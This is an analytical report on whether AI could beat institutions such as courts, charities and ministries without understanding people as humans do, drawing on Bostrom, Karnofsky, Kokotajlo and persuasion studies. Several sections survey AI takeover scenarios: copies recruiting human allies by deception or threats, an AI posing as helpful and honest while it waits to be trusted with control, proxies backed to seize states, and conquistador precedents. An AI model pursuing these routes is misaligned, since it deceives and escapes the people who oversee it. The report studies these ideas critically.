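# Can AI Outperform Human Institutions Without Understanding People as Well as Humans Do?

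## What the question asks

In this report, an institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules through which many people act together, such as a firm, a court, a market or a ministry. Institutions do most of the large-scale work of human societies, including settling disputes, setting prices, paying pensions and treating the sick. They depend largely on what people know about one another. For example, a judge assesses a witness's credibility, a manager works out why two colleagues will not cooperate, and an official guesses how taxpayers will react to a new form.

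Most comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and people have tested one machine against one person, for example at chess or in an exam. Some researchers now compare AI with whole organisations. This raises the question of whether AI could do an institution's work better than the institution does, even if it understands people less well than humans do or in a quite different way. Understanding people here means being able to predict what they will do and knowing in practice how to act acceptably among them.

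### Three claims

The question contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One possibility is that AI exceeds institutions at social and institutional work without human-level social understanding. A bypass is any way of reaching a social or institutional result that does not draw on that understanding. Suppose a tax office checks declarations against bank records. A machine that checked every declaration each night might collect more tax than the office does and still know less about people than the office's clerks do.

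A separate claim is that a machine could model people better than they model themselves. This compares the machine with people's own beliefs about their traits, motives and future behaviour, not with institutions. A system might predict which gym members will still be coming in March better than the members themselves do, but be bad at running a gym.

The last claim is that AI must reach a certain level of capability before it can do either of these things. People who agree that a vastly superhuman system could do both can still disagree about a system that is faster and cheaper than an ordinary person but no smarter overall.

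The question is only meaningful for AI systems whose abilities are uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Understanding people is presumably one of those domains, so a system that met this definition would understand people at least as well as humans do, and the question would not arise. Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may well be "jagged", meaning far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

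Genewein and colleagues also discuss why a machine's understanding of people might differ in kind from a human's. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that humans take in and give out information slowly compared with how much they process internally, and that this bottleneck forces them to build deep models of the world and of each other. A machine that exchanges data at high speed may not need such models, so it may never form them or may form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to give large models some grasp of human concepts, but they leave open whether that grasp is enough.

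### The bars of comparison

The claim about institutions sets a higher or lower bar depending on which humans the machine has to beat. Five useful bars, in rising order, are an average person, an expert, a coordinated team, an institution, and the rest of civilisation together.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is usually defined by comparison with the average person. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models already are.

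Much of the older literature on superintelligence compares machines with the best individuals. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a survey, conducted well before that date, in which experts estimated when machines would greatly surpass "every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person) and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, reproduced in *AI as IA* (2025), refers to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". Neither wording mentions organisations. A machine could decide cases better than any living judge and still do worse than a court, which has clerks, appeals and several judges to a bench.

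A coordinated team is a small number of people who divide a task and talk to one another about it. For the next level up, the institution, Genewein and colleagues set an unusually specific bar. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They give the human experts only the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could win by building a superintelligence first. This group is the size of a large corporation or a whole research field, but it would perform a good deal better than either, because its performance is defined as the best that a large group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve. Real institutions, such as ministries, don't recruit that way, so a machine might overtake many of them long before it cleared this bar.

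The highest standard comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to the post, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In the book, Bostrom applies this standard to three of the powers, but he measures social manipulation against the people the AI is trying to influence. The difference matters for institutions because an AI that can persuade any official it meets has outmatched each official individually, which is much less than being able to do the work of their ministry.

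High intelligence also doesn't guarantee results. In a review quoted in the same post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to humans what a human is to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead what an elephant is to a mouse.

### Why groups outperform individuals

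The order of the bars depends on the assumption that groups do better than their members. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, treats organisations as existing superhuman intelligences made of people, and collects reasons and experiments to support the idea.

Institutions have an advantage over individuals partly because they combine many people's work. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. When many people estimate the same quantity, their random errors tend to cancel, so the average is usually more reliable than any single guess. Gordon showed this in 1924 with estimates of an object's weight, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Specialisation also lets a hospital treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could alone, and its staff can teach each other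 in an afternoon what would have taken each of them months to discover.

Groups also correct errors. In 1932 Shaw gave logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion spotted the mistake.

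The limits are less well documented. AI Impacts notes that output rarely grows in proportion to the number of people. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups outperformed individuals at solving crosswords and completing limericks, but not at composing crosswords.

Two other studies in the article bear on social understanding. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of tasks, from visual puzzles to negotiating over scarce resources. A group's success across the tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies than groups of strangers, which earlier research had found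 to be no better than individuals. So at least some of what a group adds seems to come from its members' knowledge of one another. A machine might not need an equivalent, since copies of one program can share their memories directly.

All of these experiments used small groups. AI Impacts describes its survey as incomplete and leaves open which measures large organisations do much better on than a single human. Extending the findings from teams to institutions therefore relies more on ordinary observation, such as the fact that nobody runs a hospital alone, than on experiment.

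One commenter under the article rejects the comparison between corporations and superintelligence. The commenter calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to an observer who can never find a better path to the agent's goal than the one the agent takes. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player. Corporations are not, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom outsiders had known for years to be a mistake. Another commenter replies that efficiency is relative, and that a firm may be inefficient compared with a market and still be worth studying as a powerful agent that people try to control. Both can be right, because institutions outperform individuals but also make errors that individuals can see. Those errors are where a machine could most obviously do better.

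The lower bars also involve institutions. In the preprint *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that even a single person's intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions and the handing down of knowledge. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who sees the "collective brain" as the true unit of human intelligence. If that is correct, the average person in these comparisons is already partly the product of schools, laws and markets.

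### Prediction, know-how and standing

An institution also has standing, which is the authority and trust that other people grant to a person, body or system. Standing is distinct from skill, so no measure of ability captures it. A charity's fundraising department needs to predict, know how to ask for donations, and have standing. A machine could have any one of these without the other two.

Predicting who will give depends largely on records. *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (2015) reports on DonorsChoose.org, a site where people pay for school projects. A fairly simple statistical model estimated the chance that a donor would give a second time, using only information about the first gift. Its estimates were well calibrated, which means that about 30% of the donors it gave a 30% chance of returning did return. The researchers suggested that charities could use such models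 to plan their campaigns.

Predictions of who will give are easy to misuse, because knowing who is likely to give is different from knowing whose mind a request will change. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment, with over 53,000 college students, that tested prompts to renew financial-aid applications. In one year, prompting everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. When only half the students could be prompted, the better targets were those with middling chances of filing on their own, and targeting those least likely to file was detrimental. The researchers estimate that their preferred rule for picking half the students would have kept about three-quarters of the benefit. A fundraiser with an excellent list of probable donors could make a similar mistake by focusing on people who would give anyway or on people who are unlikely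 to give even if asked.

Knowing how to ask is a practical skill that includes knowing when to telephone, whether to mention a donor's late husband, and how to take a refusal so that the donor is still friendly next year. Some evidence suggests that this skill can be separate from the ability to predict others. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) had eight language models play 928 games of alliance, bargaining and shared resources. In each round the models exchanged messages, predicted each other's next moves and then acted. The researchers used the accuracy of these predictions to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour. Along with planning, it was among the least important traits for doing well. The most important were how far a model's messages swayed the others and how easily the others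 could predict it. The result needs some caution because another language model scored the influence on a four-point scale, a second scorer gave the same mark only a little over half the time, and no humans played.

Being trusted with donors' money is a matter of standing. Donors give to a charity because it has trustees, audited accounts and a name they recognise, and a stranger with better manners and a better contact list would raise much less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, but the donations went to Save the Children, and it was the charity that had the standing. Law makes a similar distinction. Bakshi writes that legal thought has long had to specify what an agent must be capable of to count as a participant in a rule-governed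 order rather than an instrument within it.

People can also revoke a very skilled actor's right to take part. The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed a hypothetical AI that traded shares so well that it acquired a significant part of the world's wealth. One member doubted that it would be allowed to keep trading. He thought the world would sooner close the stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person.

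### Four positions

Some people think social skill follows from general intelligence, so a machine with enough ability elsewhere will acquire it too. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI could use a few strong skills to build the ones it lacks. Others think speed, scale and good records can let a machine beat institutions at much of their work even if it never understands people as well as people do. A third group replies that institutions run on human social knowledge and trust, and that a machine without these would fail at the work however capable it was in other respects. A fourth group thinks the best human teams are already close to the limit of how well anyone can deal with people, so even a very large increase in capability would bring only small gains there.

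## The view that social skill follows from general intelligence

People who expect social skill to follow from general intelligence don't think AI will have to work around a poor understanding of people. They see persuasion, politics and empathy as computations in which a brain takes in information about other people and works out what to say or do. They think a capable enough machine could learn to do the same. On this view, an AI that took over a tax office would understand taxpayers at least as well as the clerks did, if not immediately, then soon.

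### Charisma and the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for this view in his essay *The Power of Intelligence* on the grounds that charisma, like book learning, comes from the brain. He wrote that many people associate "intelligence" with book learning, picturing someone like a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, and then say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys".

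Yudkowsky also argues from the range of things that brains have done. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and nobody looking at them would have predicted that they would build aircraft or eradicate smallpox. He includes social inventions as well. When sceptics ask where an AI would get money, he answers that people imagined money into existence and that it works because they keep believing in it. By the same reasoning, brains also produced markets and courts.

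*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice. That includes both an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears and the ability to reach the moon. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a machine with one of these abilities will get the other. Humans inherit the two together, but a machine gets its abilities from training, and its developers might spend years training it in engineering before anyone teaches it to calm an angry customer.

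According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading AI companies say they want systems that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to "deftly navigating social environments". But the companies could fail, so the argument that AI will become socially skilled needs a reason to expect this even if nobody manages to teach social skill directly.

### How one skill could produce the others

Nick Bostrom gives such a reason in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. He first accepts that an AI's skills may be uneven. He thinks people tend to picture a superintelligent machine as a brilliant nerd because present-day computers calculate well and miss social context, and because the people who are good with computers are often nerds. The picture could even be roughly right for a while, since an early self-improving system most needs skill at making AI better, which is close to mathematics, programming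 and engineering and has little to do with empathy.

Bostrom then distinguishes what a system can already do, its "direct reach", from what it could give itself the ability to do, its "indirect reach". *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on his book, summarises the distinction. A system that thinks very fast and a system of many cooperating minds suit different tasks, so their direct reach differs, but either could eventually build the other, so their indirect reach is the same. Bostrom applies this to skills, arguing that a system that is good enough at AI research can design new parts to give itself skills it lacks, including empathy or political acumen.

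MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to one of Bostrom's critics, similarly suggests that engineers might build a blind general AI and then have it solve computer vision.

Bostrom is less sure how long a system could have some great strengths and lack others. He can imagine an AI that designs molecular machines superbly and does nothing else well, but he points out that it might need to interpret what its users wanted, anticipate how its designs would behave in practice and obtain materials. If so, even engineering requires some understanding of people, and an AI with only technical skill is less likely than it sounds.

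### The level of capability required

The argument requires a system that is better at designing AI than its human programmers. In Bostrom's account, self-improvement begins to speed up at this point. In terms of the five bars, the system has to beat a coordinated team, or perhaps an institution, since large companies now build AI. But it has to beat them only at designing AI, and it could do that while still being worse than an average person at chairing a meeting.

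A machine would also need time to learn social skills. Bostrom says that a system's starting level hardly matters once it passes a certain minimum, but he is describing a situation with no competing agents. Most institutions have competitors or critics. If a machine needed two years to learn how to handle a ministry's staff, it might be replaced in the first year.

How long the deficit would last depends on how hard social skill is to improve. Bostrom offers a simple equation for the growth of intelligence:

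rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests treating intelligence as several abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. If social skill were fifty times as recalcitrant as programming, it would at first improve at a fiftieth of the speed. But if better programming kept doubling the optimisation power, then after six doublings social skill would be improving faster than programming did at the start. Social skill would stay poor only if its recalcitrance also rose, or if it depended on something that extra effort could not speed up.

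The philosopher David Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". He finds it reasonable to think that systems with great programming ability could create systems with even more, and that programming ability will correlate with various specific reasoning abilities. If both are true, those reasoning abilities should grow rapidly too, unless something gets in the way. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's, but lists as an open question whether other abilities would improve along with the self-improving one or "lag far behind".

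MIRI does expect a self-improving AI to learn some skills before others, such as electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps with a wider range of goals. Social skill is probably closer to engineering in this respect. A system with the goal of running a hospital would have a strong reason to learn how to deal with nurses.

### Whether more intelligence brings more power

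Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, supports his comparison with the elephant and the mouse by pointing out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He also thinks Bostrom overstates the importance of speed, because a machine that runs ten times as fast as another can only do what the slower one could do in ten times as long.

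MIRI replies that the gap between an elephant and a mouse is a poor guide, since a machine could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain. A group of AI scientists whose only advantage was that speed could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* adds that Davis confuses brain size with intelligence, and that a company whose employees suddenly did the same work ten times faster might well take over the world, unless its rivals learned the secret.

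These replies work best for tasks that consist mostly of thinking. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the time it took to build one might matter more than how fast the AI could think. Learning about people can have the same limit. An AI predicting how shopkeepers will respond to a new tax can run through a million theories overnight, but if its records don't show which theory is right, it has to wait and see what the shopkeepers do.

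Davis is closer to Bostrom on social understanding. He argues that a machine could not be a master manipulator without a good grasp of what people consider moral, because seeming amoral would put it at a great disadvantage. Although he doubts that a machine could outwit all of humanity, he thinks that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI.

MIRI is less confident that this would be easy. It argues that progress is harder to observe on ethical questions than on visual puzzles, because people disagree more about the answers. MIRI is writing about making AI safe, but the same difficulty affects Bostrom's argument. A system that improves itself needs a way to test whether it has improved, and it is much harder to test whether an apology was well judged than whether a program runs.

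More recent critics have concentrated on where power comes from. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, another forum post, argues against defining intelligence as power, because that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and "the physicists are not running the world". Yudkowsky could answer that politicians are also using their brains. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* largely accepts that answer, since it treats much of what people call charm as a kind of social intelligence. But it separates the power of the human species from the power of an individual, who lives in a world that markets and governments have already organised. A new AI system would at first be in much the same position as an individual, so the history of the species tells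 us little about how it would gain power within existing institutions.

### What "intelligence" refers to

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) claims that Bostrom's argument works only because he changes what he means by "intelligence". Sometimes he means the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do. Elsewhere he treats it as a single quantity that can go up or down, or as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

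Whether an intelligent machine would be socially skilled depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to do everything humans can do mentally, an intelligent machine can by definition manipulate people. But intelligence is then a collection of separate abilities, and there may be no single thing for the machine to keep increasing. Rapid self-improvement makes more sense if intelligence is one quantity, but a machine with a lot of that quantity would not necessarily be good at building AI, let alone at politics. Excelling at prediction and planning would help it somewhat in manipulating people, but the critic thinks manipulation takes much more than that. The critic judges a quick takeoff likely only if intelligence is a single quantity, and the full set of Bostrom's superpowers likely only if intelligence covers the whole human range.

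A commenter replies that the single quantity is a distraction, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. The commenter also suspects that a few features of the mind account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and cites the author Tim Ferriss, who has used a handful of learning techniques to learn languages, invest successfully and sell millions of books. Another commenter suggests this could be survivorship bias, since many people try similar techniques and nobody writes about the ones who fail.

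The first part of the reply seems right, and it means the view doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. It doesn't show that social skill would be among the abilities that improve, though. Human test scores offer some support for that, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But even MIRI, whose case this evidence would help, sees no obvious reason to expect a general score to be as informative for AI, especially for early systems.

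### Social ability as a human specialisation

Some critics think that humans are good with people because evolution made them so, and that general intelligence is only part of the explanation. On this view, an AI could speed up medical research yet fail completely to understand human conventions, because nobody had built it for social life.

Theories about why humans became so successful offer some support for this view. Bostrom credits greater intelligence with making people better at passing on culture. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why general intelligence should be the cause, when the change might have been specific to storing and communicating information. Another lists several theories, including Michael Tomasello's proposal that the decisive ability was sharing goals and intentions with others. If Tomasello is right, Bostrom's argument gets the order wrong for humans, because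 a social skill came first and made much of the rest possible.

A machine could still acquire the skill later, or in a different order. Humans have no evolved talent for calculus but learn it anyway, and a machine might learn tact the same way. Bostrom also expects digital minds to have dedicated software for tasks that humans reason through slowly, and developers could presumably build similar software for social life. Current language models don't start from nothing, since they train on an enormous amount of human writing. The more serious difficulty is whether writing can teach the skill.

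### Practice on people

Nicholas Kees argued in 2026 that social skill may not follow from general intelligence. Models learn about people by reading text and through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others, often according to a second model's estimate of what people prefer. Kees thinks this could teach a model to predict what people will do, believe or want. But it gives the model almost no practice at trying to influence people and seeing what happens. The model is like someone who has read every published account of negotiation but has never negotiated.

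Kees sees two ways to give AIs this practice. Developers could find a substitute that is cheap to repeat, such as having AIs try to persuade each other, or they could hire large numbers of people for the models to practise on. He guesses that good substitutes don't exist and that hiring people would be extremely expensive, so he leans towards expecting even very advanced systems to have fairly poor social skills. If he is right, social skill has high recalcitrance because practice is hard to supply, and better programming does little to change that.

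One reply is that AI companies already have a great deal of practice data, because millions of people talk to chatbots. In some of those conversations, a person says that the chatbot has changed their mind. A company could compare models by how often this happens, or by how many messages it takes. Kees's estimate of the cost therefore looks too high for persuasion in conversation. Chat data helps much less with the slower parts of institutional work. A manager may not find out for a year whether promoting one colleague over another was wise, and a chat log would rarely record the result.

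Kees names two ways his argument could fail. Improved general intelligence might produce good social skills without much practice, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect. Or an AI might become extraordinarily persuasive without good social skills, for example by knowing more than the person it was talking to. The 2026 persuasion experiments give this second possibility some support, since coached human experts could tie with the AI once it had to write at human speed and length. An AI that won arguments mainly by supplying more facts would be using a bypass, because it could do so with little understanding of the other person.

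## The view that social understanding can be bypassed

An AI that wins an argument by supplying more facts still has to persuade someone, but other ways to bypass social understanding don't require persuasion. For example, a railway that installs ticket barriers can collect fares without inspectors who can tell a forgetful passenger from a dishonest one. People who think AI could outperform institutions without understanding people well expect it to find many such substitutes. They usually cite better technology, money, a very large number of fast copies of itself, and help from humans who have the skills it lacks.

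Most of the arguments for this view come from writers who ask whether AI could seize power from humanity. A machine that could do that might still run a hospital badly. But these writers have had to work out how a machine with no body, office or friends could get things done among people, and that reasoning applies to peaceful work too.

### Technology and money

Technology can remove the need to understand people by removing the need for their cooperation. A manager who replaces two quarrelling warehouse workers with robots no longer has to find out why they quarrel. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, describes an extreme version of this in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's labour, and that this dependence helps sustain democratic institutions. AI and humanoid robots could end this dependence. He considers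 this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and finds its closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

Carvalho's scenario requires AI that matches people at mental work and robots that match them at physical work. Some dealings with people would remain, because power ends up with a human elite whose members would have to get along with one another. Bypassing social understanding also works only where people are the means of doing a job. A court can replace its typists, but it still has to deal with the two neighbours whose dispute it is settling.

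An AI with money can pay people to cooperate, but it still needs their cooperation. If it can't charm an electrician into working on a Sunday, it can offer double pay. It might be able to earn the money with only the skills of a well-paid trader or engineer, but it would also need a bank account that nobody freezes, courts that enforce its contracts and people willing to take its payments. Pay also works better for some purposes than for others. It will get a building inspector to the site on time, but it can't legally buy a favourable report, and a nurse who feels insulted may quit however much she earns.

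### Numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity if there were enough of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside Bostrom's superpowers and assumes only a system that can do whatever a human could do while working remotely from a computer. He then asks how many copies its makers could run.

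The answer is large because training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training could then supply:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years

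That is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might reach billions.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power and nothing else changed, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose figures for human-level AI arriving around 2036, and says Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher total.

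In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used actual use of the AI model GPT-5 as the starting point for its estimate. It estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do. To convert the model's output into working days, Epoch AI compared it with both the speed of human thought and the amount of text GPT-5 produced on software tasks of known length. Neither comparison measures how many distressed benefit claimants a digital worker could calm in a day.

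Copies may also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. At that speed, a 40-hour week of thinking would take 48 minutes. But a claimant on the telephone would still talk at normal speed, so the extra speed would help mostly with preparation and paperwork.

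Karnofsky's argument assumes that each copy has the ordinary social ability of a remote worker, who can negotiate a lease by email or manage staff over video, so it does not quite bypass social understanding. The số of copies makes up for their lack of genius, but would not make up for a lack of social understanding. If the copies were good at engineering and trading but poor with people, they could probably still do much of the research and earn much of the money. They would find it harder to recruit the human allies who, in his account, might rent property and servers for them.

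Karnofsky also says, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview, that a million more scientists would greatly speed up a scientific field but a million more persuasion experts would achieve little. Political campaigns spend heavily on changing people's votes, but researchers rarely find large effects. He suspects that AI does well in many persuasion studies because the questions are ones people have barely thought about and won't act on. That explanation fits the 2026 donation experiments less well, since giving money is an action, though a small donation is probably easier to obtain than a changed vote.

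### Help from people

An AI could also get people to do tasks it does badly. A human ally can sign a lease, attend a hearing and reassure a nervous supplier, which gives the AI the benefit of that person's skill and standing. Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting such allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. In the interview, he worries more about AI companions. If 1% or 10% of the population became completely loyal to their AI companions, those AIs would have many helpers.

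He also describes a route that requires much less charm. An AI could be helpful, honest and harmless, gain trust through good work, and wait while people put it in charge of more. This might be the most plausible bypass for institutions, because many already give work to whatever does it reliably. But the AI would have to avoid serious offence for years, which takes some knowledge of what people find acceptable.

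The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", so easy ways to gain it are rare, and that people, unlike software, notice a new trick and adapt. The essayist replies that Lenin, Bonaparte and Hitler took over states, so an AI could pick a suitable human and help that person do the same. The AI would need to be only somewhat better than people at persuasion, since its human proxy could do much of the politics.

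The AI wouldn't need to know in advance which proxy would succeed. It could support many and concentrate on those who made progress. Suppose each proxy has a 1% chance of taking power and the attempts are independent. With 100 proxies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The friend's point about adaptation is a good reply to this. The attempts would not be independent, because police who had uncovered three plots with an AI behind them would be looking for more.

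The essayist argues that recruits would be easy to find, citing "AI psychosis", in which people who talk to chatbots at length become deluded and sometimes wreck their lives. The essayist concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases show that chatbots can strongly influence some people, but not that an AI could choose a capable person and direct them towards a goal for years.

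Commenters on the essay disagree about how much skill the AI would need. One takes the evolutionary view of social skill and suspects that AI will become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. Another imagines a likeable AI that isn't especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it and learn to work together through it, and they do the planning. This AI would need the least skill, but it would depend heavily on its helpers. It would have to notice when one of them was incompetent or about to leave, and records of past work give only some warning of that.

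### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes taken over large states they barely understood, so the argument can be tested against history. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three cases from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, having heard rumours of a rich empire. Two years later he captured its capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had by 1513 seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade.

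Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI and isn't a historian, thinks better weapons explain only part of this. Before reading the histories, he guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour had mattered more than horses, steel weapons or guns, though he gave the ranking only a 20% chance of being right. After reading some of them, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He still thinks armour played a large part.

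He also asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy because they had learned from earlier conquests. They could tell which outrages people would tolerate, when they could break a promise and how to win over local rulers.

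If Kokotajlo is right about this, the conquests are poor examples of a bypass. Cortés knew little about Aztec society but a lot about people. His success suggests that newcomers can succeed without much local knowledge if they are good with people in general. An AI with poor social understanding might have the opposite problem. It could have read every document a ministry produced and still misjudge the minister. Kokotajlo says that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his case for AI takeover is stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. The case for a bypass would also be stronger, since weapons or luck would explain more of the result.

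Pizarro's ambush comes closer to bypassing social understanding. The Incas seem not to have expected him to seize the emperor, so he gained from their misunderstanding of him. But an ambush works best the first time, and most institutional work is more like the repeated games that Shoresh and colleagues studied, in which being predictable helped.

Some readers object that the conquests succeeded mainly because of European diseases. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also says that in Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled Tenochtitlán, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that a huge army still defended the city. He accepts that disease may have helped by causing chaos, in which case a small group with a moderate advantage may need a crisis to succeed. His reply is weakest for Pizarro, who arrived during both an epidemic and a civil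 war.

Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo sees conquest as normally a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. A commenter on the talk points out that hostile local peoples were themselves seeking partners against the strongest power in the region. It would be about as accurate to say that the Aztecs' neighbours defeated them with Spanish help as to say that Cortés did.

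The Spanish also depended on interpreters. Cortés negotiated largely through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Kokotajlo could reply that finding such people is part of diplomacy. That seems fair, but then the conquests support the idea that an AI could borrow human skill rather than do without it. Kokotajlo also grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have relied on borrowed standing, obtaining audiences only because they claimed to represent a large state.

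Taking control of an institution is also easier than doing its work. According to the same commenter, the Spanish at first governed through local elites, kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and took a very long time to establish more direct control. Another participant doubted that holding conquered territory was worth the cost. Kokotajlo answered that it usually was, or empires would not have grown. But an empire can enrich its rulers without being well run, and nothing in the story suggests that the Spanish settled disputes or fed cities better than the Aztecs had.

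### When successes add up

An AI system can make up for poor social skill by handling many more cases, provided each success adds to the total and failures do little harm. Imagine a charity with twenty canvassers who each hold 30 conversations a day and persuade 10% of the people they meet to donate. Their 600 conversations produce 60 donors. An AI system that persuades only 4% of people would match them after 1,500 conversations, and after 30,000 it would have 1,200 donors, twenty times as many. Appointment reminders and routine tax checks work in much the same way.

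The AI's advantage shrinks when there are few people to ask. In a town of 2,000 adults, the AI could speak to everyone in under two hours and find 80 donors. The canvassers would take until the fourth day but find 200. Because their success rate is two and a half times the AI's, the AI finds more donors only if the town has more than two and a half times as many people as the canvassers have time to reach. If the campaign lasts ten days, they can reach 6,000 people, so the AI needs more than 15,000 people to ask.

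The AI also gets many more refusals, with 28,800 in a day of 30,000 conversations compared with the canvassers' 540. If many of those 28,800 people found the call irritating and ignore the charity next year, the AI will have raised this year's donations partly by damaging the charity's reputation.

Many important institutional decisions rest with one person or body, such as a judge ruling on an application, a regulator granting a licence, or the other side in a negotiation accepting an offer. If the AI has a 4% chance of persuading a judge, its capacity for another 29,999 conversations does not help. Seventeen independent attempts would give it about an even chance (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50%), but repeated attempts on the same judge are not independent, because the judge remembers earlier refusals. Courts also generally limit attempts to reargue a settled point. A company looking for an investor is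 better off, because it can approach hundreds and needs only one to agree.

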